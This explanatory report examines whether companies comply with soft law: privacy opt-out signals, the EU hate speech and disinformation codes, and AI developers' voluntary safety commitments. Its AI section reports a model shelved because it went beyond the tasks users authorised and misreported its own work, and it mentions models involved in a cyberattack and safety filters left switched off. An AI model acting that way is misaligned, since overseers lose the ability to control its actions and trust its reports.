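The first three figures come from Hausladen and colleagues and earlier research they cite, and the last two come from *One String to Rule Them All* (Aziz and Wilson, 2026). The samples differ, so small changes between them mean little. The figures also leave out many sites. In Hausladen's sample, about two-thirds of the sites that seemed to sell or share data had no privacy string.

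Recording an opt-out is closer to declared compliance than to actual compliance, so Aziz and Wilson also checked what popular websites did after a user opted out, through GPC or by other means. Between 57% and 64% loaded fewer tracking pixels (tiny invisible images that report a visit), but only 5–7% stopped loading them altogether. Some of the remaining tracking may be legal, because the law lets a site keep sending data to a company that works only on the site's behalf. Sites' contracts with these companies are private, so outsiders can't tell how much of the remaining tracking is legal.

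California's enforcement cases show how a company can appear to comply without doing so.

- **Sephora** paid $1.2 million in 2022 in a case over ignoring GPC.
- **Tractor Supply**, a chain of rural supply stores, paid $1.35 million in 2025. It ignored the signal, and its "do not sell" link led to a form that didn't stop advertising trackers (RiskTemplate's *Data Privacy* (2026)).
- **Disney** agreed to pay $2.75 million in a settlement announced in early 2026. It applied GPC only to the device that sent the signal, even when the user was logged in, as the law firm Koley Jessen (2026) explains in *Lessons for Businesses From 2026's First California Privacy Enforcement Actions*.
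- **PlayOn Sports**, which sells tickets to school events, was fined $1.1 million in March 2026. Its websites were not set up to recognise GPC (JD Supra's *CalPrivacy Fines PlayOn Sports $1.1M for CCPA Opt-Out and Notice Violations*).

Regulators can check GPC as easily as researchers can, which raises the chance of detection. But they have brought few cases compared with the thousands of sites that fail the test, and a fine of $2.75 million is small for Disney. The expected sanction (p × S) is therefore low for most companies, which may be why compliance seems to have stalled below 50%.

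GPC is technically almost identical to Do Not Track but won far more compliance, which is good evidence that a legal duty helps. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) found that when California narrowed its law in 2023 to exempt some smaller businesses, most of the sites that removed their opt-out links offered no other way to opt out. The paper infers that these sites were no longer covered. If so, many had offered the choice only because the law required it.

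The comparison can't show how much of the difference the law caused. GPC's request is more clearly defined than Do Not Track's was, and GPC arrived when many websites had already bought consent software to comply with other privacy laws, which made honouring it cheaper. The legal duty was also not enough by itself to make most sites comply. California's attorney general had said by 2021 that businesses must honour GPC, but in August 2022, the month of the Sephora settlement, only 12% of the sites tested did so. A better test would be to send the signal to the same websites from states with and without such a law. Even this test could understate the law's effect, because some companies extend Californians' opt-out rights to people in other states.

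## What did codes of conduct for online platforms achieve?

After the EU's code on illegal hate speech began in 2016, companies reviewed complaints much faster and removed far more of the posts that testers reported. Some of that improvement disappeared after 2020, and companies mostly did worse in tests they probably didn't know about. The EU's code on disinformation achieved less. X left it, and the large platforms cut their commitments by 31% before the code gained legal weight.

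### The hate speech code and its test

In May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed on a three-page code with the European Commission. They promised to review most notices of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and to remove the posts that were illegal. Eight more companies joined later.

The code covered speech that was already a crime, mainly public incitement to violence or hatred. An EU law from 2000 also exposed platforms to liability if they knew of illegal content and didn't act quickly, and the code added a specific time frame.

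The Commission tested the companies in rounds of about six weeks:

1. Organisations that work against hate speech looked for posts they considered illegal and reported them as ordinary users.
2. If a platform ignored the notice, they could report the post again through a channel reserved for "trusted flaggers", organisations whose expertise the platform recognised.
3. They recorded how long the platform took, whether it removed the post and whether it replied. The Commission then published the results.

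Twelve organisations took part in the first round. By the seventh there were 36, from 21 countries, and they sent 3,634 notices.

| Results published | Reviewed within 24 hours | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| Mid-2017 | 51% | 59% |
| January 2018 | 82% | 70% |
| February 2019 | 89% | 72% |
| June 2020 | 90% | 71% |
| October 2021 | 81% | 62.5% |
| November 2022 | 64% | 64% |
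| April 2026 (revised code) | 58% | 61% |

Agence Europe gives the figures for the first and fifth rounds, and the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2021) gives those for the sixth. The last row comes from Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct*. The Commission changed its method for the round in the last row, so the small drop since 2022 means little.

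Removal rates differed widely between companies, which the averages don't show. The European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022) shows Facebook's removal rate rising from 28.3% in the first round to 87.6% in the fifth, then falling to 69.1% in the seventh. YouTube's rose from 58.8% to 90.4% from one round to the next. Twitter always removed less than half of what the organisations reported.

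All the companies in the 2022 results still kept their promise on speed, because the code only required them to review a majority of notices within 24 hours. A company could therefore get much slower and still comply.

### What the test missed

Michalon (2025), in *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech*, reports that the Commission told the companies roughly when each test would take place but withheld the exact dates. The companies could probably also detect a sudden rise in notices. One person he interviewed said that in the companies' European offices "no one takes sick leave or goes on holidays" during the test. When he asked the participating organisations how accurately the results represented platforms' usual conduct, their average score was about 2.7 out of 5 in both 2019 and 2022.

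Some of these organisations also ran their own tests outside the official rounds. One group compared its 2019 and 2020 results with data its members had collected in official rounds. With few exceptions, platforms removed more posts within 24 hours during the official rounds. A larger project tested five platforms continuously in 2023 and 2024, with at least 1,700 cases for each. Most of the platforms fell well short of their commitments.

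The size of the gap is uncertain because the organisations campaign against hate speech and did not report exactly the same posts in each period. A Commission official told Michalon that companies handled hate speech the same way whether or not they knew about the test. But in 2020 the Commission acknowledged that comparable evaluations at other times had produced different results (EU Reporter, *Commission publishes EU Code of Conduct on countering illegal #HateSpeech online*, 2020).

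The test also couldn't show whether companies made the right decisions. A removal counted as a success whenever an organisation considered the post illegal, and no court checked that judgement, so a platform that deleted every reported post would have scored 100%.

Companies disputed some notices. In 2022, Facebook disagreed with 15.5% of them and left 30.9% of the reported posts online. Even if it left up every disputed post, it also left up about 15% of the reported posts without disputing the notice. Disputed notices therefore account for at most about half of the posts Facebook left up.

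The results of the 2025 test are harder to interpret. The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) stated that the platforms kept their commitment to review most notices within 24 hours. The *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026) by INACH, the network of organisations that coordinated the test, gives results for each platform.

| Platform | Reviewed within 24 hours | Removed after an ordinary user's notice | Removed after a trusted organisation's notice |
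|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 72% | 60% | 36% |
| Instagram | 82% | 39% | 17% |
| TikTok | 77% | 62% | 67% |
| X | 55% | 53% | 53% |
| YouTube | 20% | 27% | No data |

YouTube's 20% seems to contradict the Commission, but it may be too low, though outsiders can't tell by how much. INACH counted a notice as reviewed only if the platform responded, so a platform that reviewed a post and left it up without replying would be counted as not having reviewed it. The Commission also reports that every tested platform except X disputed many cases or classified them as errors, often because the organisations had used the wrong reporting channel.

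Fast review doesn't guarantee removal. In 2025 the Slovak organisation digiQ found that TikTok took a median of half an hour to assess ordinary users' notices of illegal content, but nearly 80% of the content stayed up (INACH's *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*). Facebook took a median of 41 days. Platforms removed over 85% of the content reported through their channels for expert organisations.

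### Did the code cause the improvement?

The biggest increase in removals came while Germany was preparing a binding law. The German justice ministry had a separate voluntary arrangement with Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, and the organisation jugendschutz.net tested it in much the same way. In early 2017 it found that YouTube removed 90% of the illegal posts reported by ordinary users, Facebook 39% and Twitter 1%. The justice minister presented a bill that March, and parliament passed it in June. From January 2018, large social networks had to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and a company that systematically mishandled complaints risked a fine of up to €50 million.

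Under the EU code, the average removal rate rose from 28% to 59% before the German parliament voted on its bill. But the companies already knew about the bill, and the Commission was warning that it might legislate too. The German law can't directly explain improvements in other countries, though a company that hires and trains reviewers for one country may improve its work elsewhere.

The official tests covered only companies that had signed the code, and the first took place months after they signed, so the tests provide no comparison group or baseline. The code probably helped by giving companies a specific target and publishing their results, but the threat of binding law also contributed.

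The decline after 2020 is consistent with this. In December 2020 the Commission proposed the Digital Services Act (DSA), a binding law on how online platforms handle illegal content and other risks, and the results fell in the next two rounds. Once a law was on its way, good results under a voluntary code could no longer prevent it, so companies lost part of the benefit of complying (B in the decision rule above). The timing alone doesn't prove that the proposal caused the decline, and the pandemic also disrupted content moderation. Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter can't have caused it, because the seventh round ended in May 2022, five months before he bought the company.

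### The disinformation code

The code on disinformation deals with a harder subject, because most false or misleading claims are legal. Facebook, Google, Twitter and the browser developer Mozilla signed the first version in 2018. The code's commitments include cutting off advertising revenue from misleading content, making political advertising more transparent, and supporting researchers and fact-checkers (Torrente, 2026, *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA*).

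The companies reported on their own progress, and in 2020 the EU's national media regulators complained that the figures were too general to verify country by country. The strengthened 2022 version contained 128 specific measures, according to Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments*, and required more detailed reports. Twitter's first report under it, in early 2023, contained no information on its work with fact-checkers, and Twitter left the code that May.

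In February 2025 the Commission and the board of national regulators were still asking platforms to fill gaps in their data, according to a copy of the announcement from Press Club Brussels. They also asked for further work on the "structural indicators", which are meant to measure, for example, how common disinformation is on each platform. Without reliable indicators, a company can report how many posts it labelled, but nobody can tell whether its users see less disinformation.

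The remaining companies reduced their commitments in early 2025, shortly before the code gained legal weight. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* calculated the 31% cut and found most of the companies' justifications vague or insufficient. According to Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation*, Google and Microsoft dropped all the fact-checking measures, and they and TikTok dropped all the measures on political advertising. TikTok's decision may have changed little, because it had banned political advertising since 2019. Meta kept its fact-checking commitments for the time being, although it was ending its fact-checking programme in the US.

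These withdrawals may have changed companies' promises more than their behaviour. *The moment of truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation*, from EFCSN, a network of European fact-checking organisations, argues that some platforms had ignored their commitments for years before formally abandoning them. The network has a financial interest, since platforms pay fact-checkers for their work. But its account would explain why the companies withdrew when they did. They had faced few consequences for breaking their commitments under the voluntary code, and auditors were about to start checking compliance.

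Large platforms did not leave the hate speech code as they had left the disinformation code. X left the disinformation code but is among the twelve signatories of the revised hate speech code. The hate speech code adds less to what companies already have to do, because it covers illegal posts and still requires a platform to review only half the notices within 24 hours.

### What legal recognition changed

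The Commission and the board of national regulators recognised the revised hate speech code under the DSA in January 2025 and the disinformation code that February, with effect from 1 July. Both are now legally backed codes, like the EU's code for general-purpose AI, but companies can still leave them.

The legal consequences apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The DSA requires these companies to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including the spread of illegal content. The Commission has said that full adherence to the disinformation code may count as an appropriate way to reduce risk (European Commission). It uses both codes as benchmarks when it judges compliance with the DSA, but following one does not guarantee compliance. A company that breaches the DSA itself can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

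An independent auditor must also check each year whether these large signatories keep their commitments. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found broad compliance with the hate speech code but uneven results on removing content. This is better evidence than a company's own report, though the platforms choose and pay their auditors. The audits were least conclusive where the Commission was already investigating. For this reason, auditors gave no overall opinion on Facebook or Instagram. X's auditor gave a negative overall opinion because of the open investigations, although it gave no negative opinion on any individual obligation.

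By early November 2026 the Commission had fined three companies under the DSA, according to the European Commission's list of its enforcement actions.

| Date | Company | Fine | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | X | €120 million | Misleading "verified" badges, a poor advertising archive and limits on researchers' access to data |
| May 2026 | Temu | €200 million | Illegal products |
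| July 2026 | AliExpress | €550 million | Unsafe or illegal products |

None of these fines punished a company for breaking a promise in either code. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 partly over illegal content and disinformation, but its only fine against X so far concerns transparency. The US government contests that fine, which the EU said in September 2026 it was ready to defend (Noovo Info's *L'Europe est «prête à défendre» son amende contre X, contestée par Washington* (2026)).

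The Commission enforces the duty that the codes are meant to help companies meet. On 3 December 2026 it provisionally found that Meta had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026)). A similar case about hate speech or disinformation would give companies a stronger reason to follow the codes.

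It is too early to say whether recognition improved conduct. INACH reports that platforms removed more and responded faster in late 2025 than in the previous year's exercise. But large platforms had also been under the DSA's binding duties on illegal content since 2023, so those duties, rather than the code, may explain the improvement.

### Informal pressure and lawful speech

Critics of the hate speech code object that the Commission used it to obtain removals it could not have ordered. A government that wants to ban a post normally needs a law, and the author can ask a court whether the post broke it. The 2016 code asked companies to check notices against their own rules first, and against national law "where necessary". A company's rules can prohibit much more than the law does. If the company removes a lawful post under those rules, the author has no government decision to challenge,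 and a judge may never consider whether the post was legal. Two digital rights groups, EDRi and Access Now, withdrew from the Commission's talks with the industry over the code in 2016.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that officials may criticise speech and try to persuade companies to stop supporting it, but may not threaten them with punishment to suppress it. This distinction between persuasion and coercion is hard to apply to the EU code, because the Commission's main threat was to propose a law, which it is entitled to do.

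Defenders can reply that the code concerned speech that national criminal law already prohibited, and that companies did not simply obey, since they left more than a third of the reported posts online in 2022. They removed 69.6% of reported calls for murder or violence but 59.1% of reported defamatory words or images about a group, which suggests that they considered what the posts said. Users also had some access to the courts. In 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that Facebook's terms for deleting hate speech were invalid because they did not guarantee users notice and a chance to respond.

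The DSA has since added protections that the 2016 code lacked. A platform must tell users why it removed a post and let them appeal. Users can also take the dispute to an independent body or a court. These rights don't always work well in practice. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally criticised how Meta handled reports of illegal content and users' appeals, and Meta's promises to fix the problems became binding only in November 2026 (European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*).

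The objection is therefore weaker now than in 2016, when the code itself gave users no right of appeal. It is weaker still for the disinformation code, because that code relies heavily on advertising rules, transparency and fact-checking, and X was free to leave it.

Nobody knows how many lawful posts companies removed because of the hate speech code, since the official tests counted only posts that the organisations considered illegal. The Commission could find out more by having independent lawyers select offensive but lawful posts, then reporting them in the same way and counting how many the companies remove.

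## Have AI companies kept their voluntary commitments?

The leading AI companies have kept many of their voluntary commitments, but mostly the less demanding ones. By the end of 2024, the companies that had made promises to the White House had published evidence of keeping, on average, about half of them. Twelve of the twenty companies that promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework had done so by December 2025. But by July 2026, four of the largest developers had weakened their most demanding promise, to stop if a model became too dangerous.

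### What the companies promised

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, for example, to look for dangerous behaviour by attacking their own models (red-teaming), to share information about risks, and to label AI-generated sound and images. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards.

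Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that companies had promised in the White House commitments to test their models but had not explained how the results would affect the decision to release them. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company that never overtook its rivals had promised very little. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best existing model.

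Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more had joined by February 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) quotes the main promises. Each company promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and to explain what it would do if a model reached one. It would not develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below the threshold. Companies were to publish these plans in a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

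Anthropic published the first of these safety frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The frameworks consist mainly of if-then commitments. For instance, if a model could give serious help to someone building a biological weapon, the company must block such requests and guard the model's weights more closely. Safety frameworks are an unusual kind of soft law because the company that has to follow one also writes it and can rewrite it.

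### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked the 2023 promises in the most detail, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They drew 30 yes-or-no indicators from the wording of the eight commitments and applied them to all 16 companies. A company earned a point only if material it had published itself by 31 December 2024 showed that it met the indicator.

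Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team discussed the rest. Two people guessing at random would have agreed on about half, so the scores involve a fair amount of judgement.

Companies scored 53% on average, or 52% according to the abstract of Wang and colleagues' conference version. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

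| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 17% |

The 92% score for labelling is inflated because half the companies made no audio or image models and automatically received full marks. The companies that did make them averaged 84%, which would still be the highest score in the table.

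Companies complied most where they had their own reasons to act. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models. But only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

### How the study scored model weights

The researchers used three indicators for the commitment on model weights: whether a company kept its weights in a secure environment, had a programme to detect threats from its own staff, and limited access to people who needed it for their jobs.

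| Company | Secure environment | Insider threat programme | Limited access | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | 67% |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | 33% |
| Google | No | No | Yes | 33% |
| The other 11 companies | No | No | No | 0% |

The companies earned 8 of the 48 available points, which is 17%. (Wang and colleagues also give an average of 23%. The difference comes from Palantir, which has all three points in their tables but appears in their text among the eleven companies with none.)

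"No" in this table means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Anthropic received no point for limited access because it described tools for managing access in its policy without specifying that they restricted access to the weights. Google received no point for a secure environment, though it is unlikely to store some of its most valuable property carelessly.

Companies also have a good reason not to publish every detail of their security, since attackers could use it. Wang and colleagues accept this but argue that each indicator was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without much risk.

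### What the scores leave open

The study scored companies on what they disclosed, so it may understate or overstate their actual compliance. A company scores zero for a commitment it keeps but doesn't disclose, and it can earn the point by describing a weak programme. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta, for example, received the point for protecting children because of its work with two child protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

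However, Wang and colleagues didn't accept every claim companies made. Meta claimed to have shared information with other companies by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce got no point for its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws, because it didn't state that the scheme covered its AI systems.

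Vague wording makes some of the promises almost impossible to break. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Google, Microsoft and Meta ran bug bounties that excluded jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, thought that even a scheme with such gaps arguably met the commitment. The article also reported that OpenAI's scheme excluded problems with its models, but Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for bug bounties at the end of 2024. OpenAI may have improved its scheme by then, or the two assessments may have used different standards.

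The study also has no baseline or comparison group. The researchers searched for anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, about six months before the first companies signed, so a company could earn points for things it was already doing. They scored only companies that had signed the commitments.

A selection effect probably explains part of the gap between companies. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%, although both groups had at least 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. Some of the later companies also had less to report. Palantir and Salesforce, for example, signed essentially the same text as OpenAI but are not mainly developers of frontier models.

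The study is therefore good evidence that the public could verify only about half of what companies had promised, but weak evidence about whether the promises changed what companies did.

### Who published a safety framework?

The Seoul promise to publish a framework is much easier to check. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. As of December 2025, it showed that twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

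Six companies had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Zhang and colleagues count all eight as failing to keep the commitment.

That is the latest full count, but newer evidence on two of the companies suggests little progress. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine developers in July, found that Z.ai (Zhipu's new name) still had no framework and recommended that Mistral publish a full one. Inflection's missing framework matters less than the others, because the company lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024 and is no longer a serious competitor at the frontier. Mistral, MiniMax and Z.ai still release models that many people use.

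In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed their own set of commitments, one of which was to assess the safety of models before release. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by the consultancy Concordia AI that found only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of any risk evaluation.

A company can publish a safety framework without promising much in it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against a list of good practices. The median score was about 18%, and a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every point would score 54%. The frameworks were often too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept its commitments.

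### Late and missing safety reports

Companies also promised, under the White House commitments, to publish a safety report for every significant new model they released. Three well-known cases from 2025 show how a company can miss the deadline and still argue that it did nothing wrong.

- **Google** made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published its first safety information about three weeks later. It described the initial release as experimental.
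- **OpenAI** released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.
- **xAI** released Grok 4 in July and published a report on it in August.

Google and OpenAI relied on terms ("experimental" and "frontier") that they applied to their own products. Each decision is defensible by itself. GPT-4.1, for example, was less capable than some of OpenAI's other models, on which the company had reported. But if companies decide which releases count, the commitment covers only the models they choose. A late report is also less useful, because customers are already using the model. Wang's study wouldn't detect the delay, since it gave late reports the same points as punctual ones.

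### Frameworks that changed as the thresholds came near

The best early test of a safety framework came in May 2025, when Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4. The company could not clearly rule out that the model had reached its threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons, so as a precaution it switched on the stronger protections that its policy required. This is good evidence that the policy influenced its conduct.

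Two other facts make the case less impressive. In the same month, Anthropic revised its policy so that the new security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The protections also had a large gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters didn't run on conversations with the company's contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in a risk report, and no outsider could have found it by reading the policy or testing the public product.

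METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 or later. The February 2026 version dropped the commitment to pause development if safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic cited a collective action problem, meaning that if one company pauses alone, the others carry on. METR's policy director worried that without clear thresholds, risk could rise so gradually that nobody would react.

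Other companies have also loosened their commitments. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally.

Critics usually underrate the companies' argument. When some lenders held back under the leveraged lending guidance, others took over the business. Similarly, if Anthropic stopped and a less careful developer took its customers, the world might be no safer. Companies also wrote the early frameworks before they knew what dangerous models would look like, so some revision was sensible.

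Companies already had competitors when they made their voluntary commitments, and the Seoul commitment not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks contains no exception for competition. A pledge to pause doesn't restrict a company until a model comes close to the threshold. Several companies weakened their pledges as their models became much more capable, which is when the pledges would have started to matter. A company that does this may still comply fully with its own framework, but it is harder to see how it complies with the Seoul commitment.

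### Outside grades

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. For its July 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Comparing the grades with the Seoul list shows that the existence of a framework is a poor guide to how well a company performs.

| Company | Seoul commitments | Framework by December 2025 | Grade for framework | Overall grade |
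|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Yes | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Signed | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | Signed | Yes | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | Signed | No | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | No | D- | D- |
| xAI | Signed | Yes | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | No | F | F |
| Mistral | Signed | No | F | F |

xAI is the clearest example of a gap between declared compliance and what outsiders could find. The Future of Life Institute (2025) had recorded xAI's framework as published and substantially implemented, based on the company's own answers to a survey. In 2026 the reviewers found no procedure linking xAI's thresholds to its decisions about releasing models, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. OpenAI had described its own implementation more modestly, as still in progress, but got better grades.

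The index has limits as a measure of compliance. Most of its indicators concern good practice in general, so a company can lose marks without breaking a promise. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute itself organised. The reviewers also rely heavily on published material, as Wang and colleagues did. But although the two studies used different methods, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in both, and no company came close to full marks.

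### OpenAI holds back a model

The strongest evidence that safety commitments can slow a company's work comes from OpenAI in the second half of 2026. Its models had been involved in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI didn't find out until a week later. Fortune (2026) reports that the company then paused training new models for two weeks while it added monitoring and isolated its test environments.

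In August, OpenAI told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra. OpenAI expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that days before a further announcement about these pauses, Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were good enough for it to continue.

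OpenAI then cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra altogether, having planned to launch it in October (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, explains that the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it stayed within the tasks users had authorised and whether it accurately reported what it had done.

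OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to use in ChatGPT and its coding product, even though the model was only somewhat worse than its predecessor on these tests. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision publicly, which makes it harder for the company to quietly release a similar model later.

It is less clear that OpenAI was keeping a voluntary commitment. The company judged the model against its own standards, and outsiders can't tell whether its published framework required the same result. OpenAI also had other reasons to be careful. It had just had an embarrassing security failure, it was preparing for an expected stock market listing, and customers don't want a model that misreports its own work. In the decision rule used earlier, R and B were unusually high. OpenAI also lost little from the delay, because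 it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The episode shows that a leading company will delay a product over safety tests, but it doesn't show that the company would stop for long if its competitors kept going.

### Anthropic and its own threshold

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for how much AI speeds up AI research. This matters because a company whose models help build better models could lose control of the pace of development. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up but put it below a factor of two.

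Anthropic was less confident in the private version of its report. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's central estimate there was that research had sped up by a factor of just under two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, which had access to the private report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

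On the same day, METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 for that estimate. This range is too wide to establish that Anthropic had passed a factor of two, but the estimate does suggest that the public report should have told readers how close to that factor the company thought it was.

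Five days later, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold. The statement appeared in an amended S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Under the policy, the threshold applies if the company either observes or expects enough acceleration. Anthropic based its statement on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

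These events support two different views of Anthropic's compliance. The company gave a critical outsider access to private data, accepted the publication of an unfavourable conclusion, and then declared that it had met a threshold that would have been more convenient to avoid. It had also responded to an earlier review, in which METR (2026) judged in May that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR expected the company to revise the public version. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who often criticises AI companies, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic didn't have to disclose.

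On the other hand, readers of the public report had a more reassuring account than METR did for almost three months, and they still can't check the later one. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. But the public has to trust METR's judgement. METR also worked with Anthropic on the original policy in 2023, so it is not a complete outsider, though its criticism suggests that this hasn't made it lenient.

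The timing doesn't prove that METR's review caused Anthropic's statement. Securities law may have influenced it more, because a company that misleads investors in an S-1 can face expensive lawsuits. If so, binding law made a voluntary threshold more credible.

### The dismissed OpenAI researchers

Outside evaluators depend on people inside the companies, and a dispute at OpenAI shows that this reliance can be fragile. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reported that the company dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information.

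All three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three also feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

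Nobody outside OpenAI can tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared. A company must be able to protect secrets, including ones that would help an attacker. But even if OpenAI acted properly, other employees may become more cautious about what they tell evaluators. The White House commitments included a promise to empower trust and safety teams. In Wang's study, only Google and Inflection earned a point for that promise, and OpenAI did not.

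### Could outsiders check a limit on capability?

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that they suggested using perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

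Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word. (Models actually predict tokens, which are often parts of words.) If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the n words that really came next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gave the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is 4, which is about the uncertainty of a choice between four equally likely words. A better model might give each word a probability of 1/2, for a perplexity of 2.

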